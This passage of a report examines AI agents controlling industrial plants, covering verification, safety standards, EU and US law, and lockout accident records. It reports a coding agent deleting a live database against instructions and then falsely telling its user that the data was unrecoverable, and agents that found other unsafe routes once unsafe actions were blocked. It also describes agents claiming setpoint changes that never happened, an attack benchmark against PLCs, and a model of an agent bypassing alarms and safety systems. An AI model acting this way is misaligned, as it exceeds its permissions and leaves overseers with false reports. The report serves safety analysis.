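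The same misreading could be dangerous at pump B. Suppose a signal called PERMIT_B turns on when a maintenance permit is open, and the agent takes it to mean permission to start. It writes code that starts the pump only when PERMIT_B is on, and a property that requires the same. The proof succeeds, but the program blocks starts when no permit is open and can start the pump while the fitter is working on it.

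Someone other than the agent should therefore write the properties, working from the plant's documents. Having a language model translate the engineers' rules into formal ones is risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 25 to 34 per cent of such translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Many of the others would still have looked correct, because a statement can follow the language's grammar and mean the wrong thing.

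A proof also applies only to the version of the program that the engineers checked, and only if the controller runs it as modeled. If the agent changes one line afterwards, the engineers need a new proof. The proof does not show whether the maintenance block is on when it should be.

### What the checks can know about pump B

If the fitter's permit is open and the software can read it, the agent's start request fails at acceptance because an open permit withdraws write access. The checks would also stop a request for a pump outside the agent's role, a speed above the limit, or a start without a recent approval. In the air-handling plant, all of the safety layer's refusals were for similar errors.

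But if the fitter had signed off and then gone back to the pump for her spanner, the permit system would show the pump as free, so the request would pass all six steps.

A hand-operated valve causes a similar problem. If somebody has shut the valve on pump B's inlet and the valve has no position switch, no tag shows that it is closed. The checks pass, the motor starts, and the pump runs without water until it overheats. Meanwhile the flow from pump A keeps falling. The plant could fit a switch to the valve, or require an operator to confirm that the valve is open before pump B goes on standby.

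A false sensor reading is harder to deal with, because it can cause errors in both the agent and the check. Suppose the flow meter on pump A is partly blocked and reads low. The agent asks to start pump B and stop pump A. The check uses the same meter, so it also registers a low flow. Comparing the meter with the current drawn by pump A's motor, or with the temperature of the reactor, might reveal the fault.

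Facts about people can be inputs too. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, a request failed because the condition "key personnel present" was false. The rule required someone to be there to supervise the change. At pump B the danger is that someone is present, but simply reversing the rule would be a mistake. If the software refused the start only when a badge reader detected a person at the pump, a reader that lost power and showed nobody there would let the start go ahead. It is safer to require a positive signal that somebody has recently found the area clear, so that a dead reader or a lost connection leads to a refusal.

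Even with good data, checking one request at a time can miss a dangerous sequence. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that used software tools to carry out transactions. With 94 per cent of the unsafe actions blocked, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe ways to act. This is a single study from a different field, and Dantas and colleagues rate most of their review's main claims at the lowest level of certainty. But agents in a plant can get around limits in a similar way. An agent allowed to change a temperature by at most 2 °C per request can raise it by 20 °C in ten requests unless the software keeps a running total.

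The agent can also start pump B indirectly by stopping pump A, which makes pump B start automatically. The mapping step can catch this if engineers list pump B's start as an effect of stopping pump A. The software then checks both changes and refuses the whole request if either is unsafe. Engineers also have to review that list whenever anyone changes the controller's program, especially if the agent wrote the change.

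## Safety functions: what standards let AI do and who must assess it

One stuck flow meter can mislead the agent, the pre-execution check and the operator who approves the request. If the reactor then loses its cooling, the safety instrumented system has to shut it down, so a plant with an AI agent depends on that system at least as much as before. International standards specify how reliable the system must be and how separate it must be from ordinary control, but they give much less guidance on AI.

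### How reliable a safety function must be

A safety function deals with one dangerous event. At the reactor, one closes the feed valve when the cooling flow falls below a limit. It fails if its flow sensor, logic or valve fails. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 61508 is the general one, used mostly by manufacturers of safety equipment, and IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process plants.

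Both standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). If the plant needs the function no more than once a year, the SIL depends on the probability that it fails when needed. If the plant needs it more often, the SIL depends on the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

| SIL | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures, if needed more than once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
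| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

The first probability depends heavily on testing. A safety valve may stand open for years, and a jam stays hidden until someone tests the valve or the plant needs it to close. Suppose the valve jams once in 50 years on average and operators test it every year. A jam then goes undetected for half a year on average, so the valve is out of action for half a year in 50, or 1 per cent of the time. If operators test it only every five years, the figure rises to about 5 per cent. An AI agent that schedules maintenance could therefore weaken a safety function without any access to it, by postponing the test to keep production running.

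These calculations work for hardware that wears out or breaks at random. A programming mistake causes a systematic failure, which recurs under the same conditions until engineers correct the design. Records of worn parts can't be used to calculate the probability of such a failure, so the standards prescribe how to specify, write, review and test the software, with stricter methods at each higher SIL. These requirements are the main obstacle to using AI in a safety function, because engineers train a model on data instead of writing it to a specification, and a reviewer has little to compare it with.

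### Keeping the layers apart

IEC 61511 requires designers to keep the ordinary control system separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless they build the control system to the safety standard as well. The standard lets them count a protective layer in the ordinary control system, such as an alarm, as reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. They also must not assume that the control system causes a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Both limits apply however good the system's record is, and they would presumably cover an AI agent that acts through it.

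Layer of protection analysis, a standard calculation, shows why separation matters. Suppose the reactor loses its cooling once every 10 years. An alarm sounds, and an operator cuts the feed soon enough in nine cases out of ten. If the operator fails, the safety system shuts the reactor down in 99 cases out of 100, the best performance SIL 1 covers. The expected number of accidents per year is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/10,000, or one accident every 10,000 years.

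An agent that can suppress alarms is useful in a control room where dozens of unimportant ones go off. In the worst case, the agent mistakes every real loss of cooling for a faulty flow meter and silences the alarm. The next table also covers an agent that can bypass the safety system.

| What the agent disables | Calculation | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 | One in 10,000 years |
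| The alarm | 1/10 × 1 × 1/100 | One in 1,000 years |
| The alarm and the safety system | 1/10 × 1 × 1 | One in 10 years |

A real agent would not make this mistake every time, but if it disables both layers in only 1 per cent of losses of cooling, the plant can expect an accident about every 910 years, 11 times as often as before. As with two checkers who share a source of error, a small chance that both layers fail together affects the accident rate more than the reliability of each layer does.

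The agent might also prevent some losses of cooling. Even if it halved them, to one every 20 years, the plant would be worse off if the agent disabled both layers in more than about one in 1,000 of the remaining losses. At that rate, a plant would have to run for 20,000 years to have 1,000 losses. No operating record could therefore show that the agent is safe enough to have this access, so the design has to deny it.

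An agent could easily get the access. Technicians bypass a safety sensor while testing it so that the test doesn't shut down the plant. Some plants let them request the bypass from an ordinary operator screen, and an agent that can use that screen can request one too. One remedy is to wire a key switch directly to the safety controller, so that no bypass takes effect until someone turns the key by hand. The controller should also reject new programs from the network unless someone has turned a second key.

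None of this protects the fitter, because the reactor's safety system responds to low cooling flow, not to a shaft turning beside her hands. Each analysis covers one dangerous event, so the plant needs a separate one for an unexpected start of pump B, where the main layer of protection is her lock.

### Buncefield

Two separate layers can both be out of order at the same time. On the night of 10 to 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. At about 3 a.m. the tank's gauge stuck. The control-room screen showed a steady level while the tank kept filling, and the ordinary high-level alarms did not sound because they used the same gauge.

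The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which should have sounded an alarm and stopped the filling when the petrol neared the top, but it did not work. Petrol poured over the side for more than 20 minutes, and at 6:01 the vapour cloud exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people. Nobody died, largely because it was early on a Sunday morning.

The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in the working position after testing. Nobody had fitted the padlock, so the switch effectively did not work after its test. The British regulators' 2011 report on the causes found that the people who installed and operated the switch did not fully understand how it worked or what the padlock was for. The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week.

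A risk calculation for Buncefield would have multiplied a small chance of a stuck gauge by a small chance of a failed switch. But the gauge kept sticking, and the switch had already failed. The calculation would have used the right method with probabilities that were far too low, because nobody had checked them against the equipment.

An AI agent with read access might have caught the first fault, because the pipeline was delivering hundreds of cubic metres an hour into a tank whose level appeared not to change. Fixed software could have detected that too. The agent could not have detected the second fault, because a high-level switch sends the same signal when it is disabled as when the tank is half full. Someone had to go to the tank, test the switch and know how the lever should look afterwards.

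### What the current standard contains on AI

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still current. Its third part, on software, lists techniques with a recommendation for each SIL. For "artificial intelligence – fault correction", the standard makes no recommendation for or against use at SIL 1 and recommends against it at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer may still use the technique at those levels after recording the reasons and agreeing them with the assessor.

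The entry covers software that forecasts and corrects faults while the system is running. It dates from a time when most industrial AI consisted of rules written by people, and it gives engineers no method for testing a neural network. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of the German accident insurers' research institute concluded that IEC 61508 had no usable information on the subject.

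In January 2024, IEC and ISO published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It describes methods and risks but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot comply with it as it can with IEC 61508. India has adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

### Three uses, six levels and three classes

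TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in designing safety functions. The AI agent at the chemical plant is an example of the second use. It falls into one of TR 5469's six usage levels, depending on how much it influences a safety function. The reactor examples are illustrations and do not come from TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
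|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A model decides when to close the feed valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for signs that the safety system's flow sensor is failing |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can then make decisions automatically | A model writes the shutdown program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A model helps to write a diagnostic display |
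| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An agent runs the cooling, and its mistakes make shutdowns more frequent |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An agent reads exported data and writes reports |

The second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully meet those standards, but additional methods of design and testing can compensate. No known methods are sufficient for Class III. One product may contain several classes. The ordinary software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

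At levels A1 to C, the report accepts Class I under existing standards and Class II with suitable extra requirements, but it identified no adequate method for Class III at the time of publication. The model must also stop learning before it goes into service, because further learning changes the behaviour that engineers tested. At level D, any class is acceptable and the model may keep learning.

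For a language-model agent, the important boundary is between levels C and D. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act, and an agent that controls the cooling pumps does that. If a language model belongs in Class III, as seems likely, the report gives no accepted way to use it at level C. A plant could aim for level D instead, which requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". Fixed limits that keep every possible action within a range an engineer has shown to be safe would be a serious attempt at this, but just telling the agent to be careful would not.

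Steimers and Bömer criticised this scheme in KAN while the report was still a draft. They pointed out that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the system is, so a model that stops a small conveyor and one that shuts down a reactor would both be at A1. They also objected that the classes depend on whether a technology can meet safety standards, not on the features of the technology itself, although the report was written because those standards did not deal with AI. Their criticism is fair. In practice, two manufacturers could put the same neural network in different classes, depending on how convincing they found their own extra tests.

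### The standards in preparation

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, that will contain requirements. An early draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, covers the same three uses. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes a second part with guidance, and a third part will give examples. According to a later BSI notice, the series applies to all types of AI, covers machine learning in detail, and considers how security threats can affect safety. Voting on a committee draft of the examples closed on 10 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. The series does not appear to have been published by early December.

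The third edition of IEC 61508 will rely on that series. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* covers Class I software directly and Class II software in combination with TS 22440. It mentions Class III software only in a note that the SIL concept can apply to hardware running software of any class. The draft for software, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*, names all three classes but does not make clear how it treats Classes II and III.

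The note about hardware could mislead buyers. A supplier could truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer running a language model, but the SIL would cover only how rarely the computer breaks down. The model could still make a dangerous decision while the computer was working perfectly.

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the third edition of IEC 61508 as expected in early 2027. An earlier schedule, in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), gave 7 September 2026 for the first part, and a later IEC calendar had the final vote on the second part closing on 13 November. If the edition appears before TS 22440, it will refer developers of Class II software to requirements that have not yet been published.

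### Are the methods good enough?

There is a good argument for allowing AI in safety functions where no conventional sensor can do the job. For example, a camera with a trained model can often detect someone crouching beside pump B, which no simple switch can do. In such cases, the alternative to an imperfect AI safety function may be no safety function. TR 5469 also describes AI as valuable mainly for its potential to reduce risk in new ways.

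They can also limit the damage a model does. TR 5469 describes architectures in which a conventional function supervises the AI and holds it within safe limits, or switches to another system when it detects a problem. Suppose a model predicts overheating and can close the reactor's feed valve early, while the conventional low-flow shutdown stays in place. The model can trigger extra shutdowns but cannot block the conventional one, so its mistakes reduce production. Frequent false shutdowns would still be a safety problem, because restarting a reactor is hazardous and frustrated operators find ways to disable a system that keeps stopping the plant.

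Showing that a model is reliable enough to replace a conventional function is much harder. To be 95 per cent confident that a function fails in fewer than one in 100 emergencies, the threshold for SIL 2, engineers need to test it on about 300 randomly chosen emergencies without a failure. SIL 3 requires about 3,000 such tests and SIL 4 about 30,000, which a simulator can run in a few days.

Choosing tests randomly is difficult because they have to resemble the emergencies that will actually happen, and the worst ones are often those that nobody thought to simulate. Suppose a camera model spots the person in 95 of 100 test pictures. It misses one in 20, which is within the SIL 1 band. But if all five missed pictures show someone partly hidden behind the motor, where the fitter has to kneel, the model may miss her every time. The average over the test pictures is a poor measure of her risk.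 The test count also starts again whenever the supplier retrains the model.

TR 5469 acknowledges most of this. It lists several problems with verifying AI, including the lack of a specification written in advance, the limits of test coverage, unpredictable behaviour and gradual drift. exida, a functional safety company, goes further in an undated talk abstract. It says the path to AI in safety systems is longer than first expected, and asks whether the methods proposed in TS 22440 suit the task or whether crucial ones remain undiscovered.

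The doubters have the better case when a life depends on a function that has no conventional backup. Their argument is weak against AI that can only add a shutdown or warn of a failing sensor, provided the plant doesn't count the AI as reducing risk in its safety calculations. In the reactor example, the calculated frequency would stay at one accident in 10,000 years, and the true frequency would probably be lower.

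### Who must assess a safety function

IEC 61508 requires someone independent to judge whether a safety function achieves what it should, and Part 1 sets the minimum degree of independence. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work but may sit in the same department. An independent department is separate from those that did the work, and an independent organisation has separate management and resources.

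| SIL | Minimum assessor | If the design or technology is new, complex or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

A safety function that uses machine learning would nearly always belong in the last column, since the standard counts novel technology and a lack of experience as reasons for more independence. A SIL 3 function based on a neural network therefore needs an outside organisation to assess it, and the AI supplier's safety team would not qualify. An assessor could use a second AI model to search the documents, but a person or organisation has to make the judgement, because those are what the scale refers to.

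The scale is weaker for AI because it measures only whether assessors are free of the developer's influence. Many independent assessors know what to look for in conventional equipment, but an outside organisation with no accepted method for testing a neural network may not learn much from assessing one.

IEC 61508 is not itself law. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a company blog post, notes that no EU directive makes it a harmonised standard, one that manufacturers can follow to show they comply with the law. Suppliers still often pay for third-party assessment, for example by one of the German TÜV testing companies.

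### European machinery law

The European Union will require third-party assessment for some AI from 20 January 2027, when Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the existing directive. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* confirms that the two will not overlap. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but a European Parliament summary lists six categories that need a third party. Four are mechanical products, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in.

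Under the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), software is a safety component if it performs a safety function and is sold separately. A company that sells a camera model that stops a robot when someone approaches would therefore need its own assessment, even if it doesn't make robots.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", as Intertek (2025) points out. The word suggests a model that keeps learning in service, but Intertek also includes models that developers trained and then froze before sale. It argues that machine learning itself is unpredictable, as well as continued learning. Intertek sells testing and certification, so this broad reading suits its business, but the reading also makes more sense of the law. At every level where AI can affect a safety function, TR 5469 accepts only models that have stopped learning.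 On the narrow reading, the law would therefore apply mainly to AI that safety engineers would reject anyway, and the AI they might accept would escape third-party assessment.

Four manufacturers' associations cited this uncertainty when they asked for a delay of at least 24 months, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay in November 2025. By March 2026 the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason, and the January date stands.

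An agent that only runs production does not perform a safety function, so these two categories do not cover it, but the European Union's rules on substantial modification may. A change to a machine, whether physical or digital, is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing one, and it makes significant new protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment. A plant that lets an AI agent start a packaging machine, and has to add a guard or an interlock as a result, may therefore take on the manufacturer's duties.

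### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act places extra duties on high-risk AI systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight. These duties were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, in addition to the machinery rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this from 27 July 2026. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two.

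The dates below come from the omnibus, as reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and from the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, with third-party assessment of self-evolving safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
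| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI safety components in other regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, call the result a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and keeps no record that would show why. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard cannot create a protection the law does not guarantee.

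The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements and third-party assessments start in January 2027. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its AI rules no later than lifts or pressure equipment. Machinery makers still face more uncertainty, because the AI Act already contains the requirements for those other products, and the ones for machinery have yet to be written. For about 18 months, assessors will have to judge AI safety components without these detailed requirements. According to EUROGIP, there are also no harmonised standards on AI available yet under the Machinery Regulation.

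The omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether many AI systems are high-risk. AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, convenience or automation unrelated to safety no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Union lets the provider determine a system's intended purpose, so a supplier might describe the agent at pump B as an optimiser. The agent would still appear to qualify as a safety component, because a wrong start could crush the fitter's hands.

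Under the AI Act, an agent that is a safety component is high-risk only if it is also part of a regulated product that needs third-party assessment or falls under one of the Act's listed uses. Water supply is a listed use but making chemicals is not, so the same agent controlling the same model of pump could be high-risk at a waterworks and largely outside the high-risk rules at a chemical plant, where a mistake may well be more dangerous.

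### The United States

No American federal law appears to require a third party to assess AI in an industrial safety function. OSHA's rule on highly hazardous chemicals requires employers to document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". OSHA has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as such a practice, so the standard's separation rule and its limits on credit for ordinary control apply indirectly to chemical plants.

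The same rule requires a written procedure for managing changes to a process's technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before a plant connected an agent to its cooling pumps, it would have to consider the effect on safety, update its procedures and train the operators. It would also have to revise the hazard analysis at least every five years, with a team that includes someone experienced in the process. The rule allows all of these people to be the company's own employees.

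OSHA does not accept a PLC as an isolating device for work on machines, which limits what any control software can do there, with or without AI. That rule does not cover how a manufacturer should prove that a camera model will stop a robot in time. From 20 January 2027, the manufacturer will probably need a third party's approval to sell the model as a safety component in the European Union, while an American factory could install the same model on the judgement of its own engineers.

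## Incident records

Where the law leaves a factory to assess its own equipment, past accidents are one of the few outside checks on that assessment. Three sets of records are relevant to AI agents in plants: accidents without AI in which isolation or checking failed, cases in which an agent was wrong about a system or about its own actions, and security tests and attacks on controllers. Figures from one set can't be used as estimates for another. A death under a brick-stacking machine shows how a check can fail, but not how often an agent would cause such a death. A test in which an agent wrecks a simulated process on instruction doesn't count as an agent error, because the agent did what it was told.

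### Counting the deaths

Official American figures on workplace deaths have no category for failed lockout. The closest category, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal occupational injuries by event or exposure*, covers people struck by running powered equipment during maintenance, cleaning or testing, and includes 44 deaths for 2024. It excludes deaths from chemical releases and from electricity, which killed 130 people that year across all kinds of work.

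When OSHA (1989) issued the lockout rule, it forecast that the rule would prevent about 122 deaths and 28,400 lost-workday injuries a year. Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2008) give the most detailed count of actual deaths in *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing*. They searched OSHA's accident summaries for the keyword "lockout" and found 592 fatal incidents in manufacturing between 1984 and 1997, with 624 deaths. They then read every summary to find out what had happened with the lockout in each case.

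| What happened to the lockout | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely not attempted | 348 | 58.8% |
| Probably not attempted | 55 | 9.3% |
| Attempted, but failed through human error | 31 | 5.2% |
| Carried out, but something mechanical failed | 7 | 1.2% |
| Unclear from the summary | 151 | 25.5% |

Excluding unclear cases, nobody had tried to lock out the machine in 403 of 441 incidents (91 per cent). A plant therefore can't assume that a lock will be in place whenever someone is inside a machine that an agent can start. The share of incidents in which lockout was definitely missing hardly changed after the rule took effect in January 1990, falling from 59.6 to 57.2 per cent.

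The 624 deaths average about 45 a year. Manufacturing is thought to account for 74 to 82 per cent of lockout-related incidents, so the total for all industries would be roughly 54 to 60 a year, about half the number OSHA expected to prevent. Either the forecast was too high or the keyword search missed many deaths.

### Deer Park

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine anyone. Its report *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026) concerns a crew in Texas who had a valid permit but opened the wrong pipe.

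On 10 October 2024, the crew had to remove 15 blinds, metal plates that block a pipe during maintenance, from one of two identical processing lines. That line was empty and locked out, but the other was running, and its gas was about 90 per cent hydrogen sulfide, which can kill almost instantly at concentrations above 0.1 per cent. At Blind 407, one of the 15, the two lines' pipes were 1.5 metres apart and unlabelled.

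The refinery's operators had hung tags directly on 14 of the blinds. Blind 407 was hard to reach, so they hung its tag on a railing above, where the two workers sent to open the joint didn't see it. The workers looked instead for the red locking devices that marked blinds in the neighbouring unit, where they had spent the previous days. They found one on the running line and began to undo the bolts. At 4:23 p.m. the joint burst open. One of the two died near the top of a ladder while trying to escape, and an employee of another contractor died about 75 metres downwind. About 12 tonnes of gas escaped before emergency responders closed the joint nearly an hour later.

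An operator standing at the joint would probably have caught the mistake. The permit called for "Ops present for each break", but the foreman thought this meant only the first opening of the day. The operator watched the crew remove 12 of the first 13 blinds before leaving for other duties, and he went home at the end of his shift, about an hour before the release. The permit covered all 15 blinds, although the refinery's procedure did not allow jobs with different hazards to share a permit. CSB concluded that an operator would probably have been present if the hydrogen sulfide piping had had a separate permit.

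A pressure test, like an absence-of-voltage test, applies only to the place where it is taken, so a test in the wrong place would not have helped. The operator had shown the crew that the pipes at the first 13 blinds were empty and had left the last two for later. If he had tested the pipe at Blind 407 that morning, he would have found it empty too, and the workers could still have opened its twin.

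Pre-execution checks would have had little to detect, because the permit named the correct blind and the locks were on the correct line. Software could have caught a different omission. The permit's box for a review of conflicting work nearby was ticked, but nobody had filled in the form for that review. Dozens of contractors were working downwind. One operator told investigators that the box "gets checked a lot without people even thinking about it". If software had blocked the permit until the form was filled in, the refinery might have postponed the job, though an operator could also have filled in the form without thinking.

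The workers could have seen the danger, because the blind on the running line was visibly in its open position. The survivor later read the positions of similar blinds correctly from photographs, but he told investigators that they had not been looking for an open blind. They had come from a unit in which every pipe was empty and believed the same was true of the new unit. Their foreman knew otherwise, but the information had not reached them.

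The refinery already had a good method for cutting pipes. An operator and the crew signed tape stuck to the pipe at the cut. After the accident, the refinery adopted a similar rule for blinds. The operator hangs a tag on the blind, and the person who will open the joint has to sign it, so both must find the right pipe before work starts. CSB found no industry standard for such markings and asked the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to write guidelines.

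The best evidence for marking comes from surgery, where hospitals must avoid operating on the wrong part of the body. Organisations in a study by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reduced the number of cases with identifiable risks of this error by 46 to 63 per cent, depending on the stage of care. The fall in actual errors may have been smaller or larger.

Two similar accidents followed in 2025. At PBF Energy's refinery in Martinez, California, operators had tagged the right place, but the contractors had no training in what the tag meant and opened another joint, starting a fire that lasted three days. At Olin's plant in Freeport, Texas, the permit named the correct part, a rupture disc (a thin plate that bursts to relieve excess pressure), but operators had isolated and tagged an identical disc on another line. The maintenance workers followed the permit and opened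 a pipe full of liquid chlorine, seriously injuring one employee.

Software could have found the Olin mistake. The permit and the tag listed different discs, so a system that made the operators scan the tag before issuing the permit would have reported a mismatch. Taking both documents to the equipment would also have revealed the mistake, but nobody did.

### Machines that started with someone inside

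Regina Elsea was a 20-year-old machine operator at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. On 18 June 2016 she entered an enclosure of robots to deal with a sensor fault. According to the Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, one of the machines started while she was inside, and a robotic arm struck and fatally injured her. Three co-workers had gone in with her (Department of Labor, 2023).

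Lockout would have prevented the start, but nobody in the enclosure had followed Ajin's written procedures for it. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers had entered such enclosures at least five times without locking out, in front of supervisors who did nothing. Supervisors had also entered without locking out on two other occasions. Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout rule, and the court ordered it to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution.

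An automatic machine that has stopped on a fault may only be waiting for a signal, and the person who clears the fault can accidentally send it. OSHA's *Employee killed when head is crushed by conveyor mechanism* describes such a case at an iron foundry in 1988. A mould had jammed in a conveyor, and one of two operators turned off the conveyor's power so they could free it. As the mould came loose, it trapped a sensor switch, which signalled a neighbouring device to push in the next mould while the other operator was in its path.

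Pressing the conveyor's start button would not have revealed the danger, because the conveyor was off. The operators needed a list of everything that could move into the space where they were working, which the preparation step in the lockout rule is meant to provide. An AI agent that recovers machines from faults would add another source of restart signals. If it restarted a line as soon as the sensors returned to normal, it would do so when someone was most likely to be reaching in.

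*Mechanic Killed While Inspecting Masonry Stacker Machine* (2006), a report by Oregon's programme for investigating workplace deaths (OR-FACE), describes a death in 2005. It is closer to the example of pump B, because the operator started the machine deliberately and didn't know anyone was there. The machine, about 15 metres long, stacked unfired masonry for the kiln. After running it for an hour, the operator idled it for about five minutes to add some pieces by hand. Meanwhile, a mechanic went underneath to look at a chain he had recently replaced, without locking out the machine or telling the operator. When the operator resumed, a moving bar crushed the mechanic's head against a beam.

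The operator could not see under the machine from the controls. The machine's alarm sounded at start-up but not when it came out of idle, and the gates to the area underneath had no switches to stop the machine when someone opened them. OR-FACE recommended a switch on each gate and an alarm followed by a delay long enough for people to get out. About an hour before the death, the plant manager had noticed an open gate, seen nobody there, and shut it. The day before, a supervisor had found the same mechanic in the area without a lock and ordered him out.

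An AI agent in the operator's place would have had the same information, that the machine was idle with no fault, and would presumably have resumed too. A gate switch would have protected the mechanic from either of them, as long as no one had bypassed it, which does happen. Manufacturing Dive reports that a supervisor at a GE Appliances factory in Alabama died in running machinery in July 2024, and that OSHA found the company had let workers bypass the machines' safety doors.

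In one incident summary that Bulzacchelli and colleagues reprint, a supervisor started an industrial mixer from a remote panel while a man was inside cleaning it. The supervisor had assumed that a small switch on the mixer was open and could not check it from there. An agent that relies on a tag to determine whether such a switch is open makes the same assumption.

Some equipment starts automatically, such as a conveyor at a Wisconsin paper mill that carried waste wood to a boiler and ran whenever the boiler needed fuel. Wisconsin FACE's *Utilities Worker Dies After Being Pinned in a Pulpwood Belt Conveyor* describes how a man with 24 years at the mill died on the conveyor in 1997, apparently while tightening the belt. The investigator could not establish whether the belt was already moving when he stepped or fell onto it. He did this job every day with the conveyor running. The mill's lockout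 programme did not cover the task, so nobody had ever been required to lock out the conveyor first.

### When agents are wrong about what they have done

The best-known cases of AI agents misjudging a system come from ordinary software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, the agent deleted a live database after he had told it to make no more changes, then told him that he could not restore the data. He restored it anyway. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

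The false report could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. Like removing write access during maintenance, Replit's remedy does not depend on the agent behaving better.

In the same month Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. By his analysis, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It moved the files one at a time to the missing folder, and each file overwrote the one before. The agent had treated a command as proof of its result. The indicator light at Three Mile Island likewise showed the command rather than the result. Checking that the folder existed before moving the first file would have prevented the loss. In a plant, the equivalent is to confirm that pump B's inlet valve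 has opened before starting the motor.

The best-documented example from 2026 involving physical equipment is still Joo and Kim's experiment, a controlled trial in which agents described setpoint changes that had never happened. The trial did no harm. News reports up to early December 2026 do not appear to describe an accident in which an AI agent's false belief about industrial equipment injured someone or damaged a plant. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because companies seldom publicise near misses and accident reports may not mention what sent the command.

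The two software cases also rest largely on accounts from the users themselves, who were unusually willing to publish them. The cases are good evidence that such errors happen, but they can't show how often. The rate also wouldn't carry over directly to a plant, where an agent may have fewer tools and stricter limits, but where an error can cause injuries that can't be reversed by restoring a backup.

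### Tests and attacks on controllers

Security researchers give agents harmful goals, so their tests show how much damage an agent could do through a controller but provide little evidence of how likely an agent with an ordinary job is to do it.

The most informative published test is *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated industrial processes. It gave agents built on five families of language models a connection to the controller and the goal of causing a harmful physical condition. A run counted as a full success only if the condition lasted for a set time. *PLCBench* scored runs using separate records of the network, the controller and the process, not the agents' own statements, which may be unreliable.

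| How far the agent got | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Never obtained a valid reading from the controller | 98 |
| Obtained a reading, but changed nothing that affects the process | 5 |
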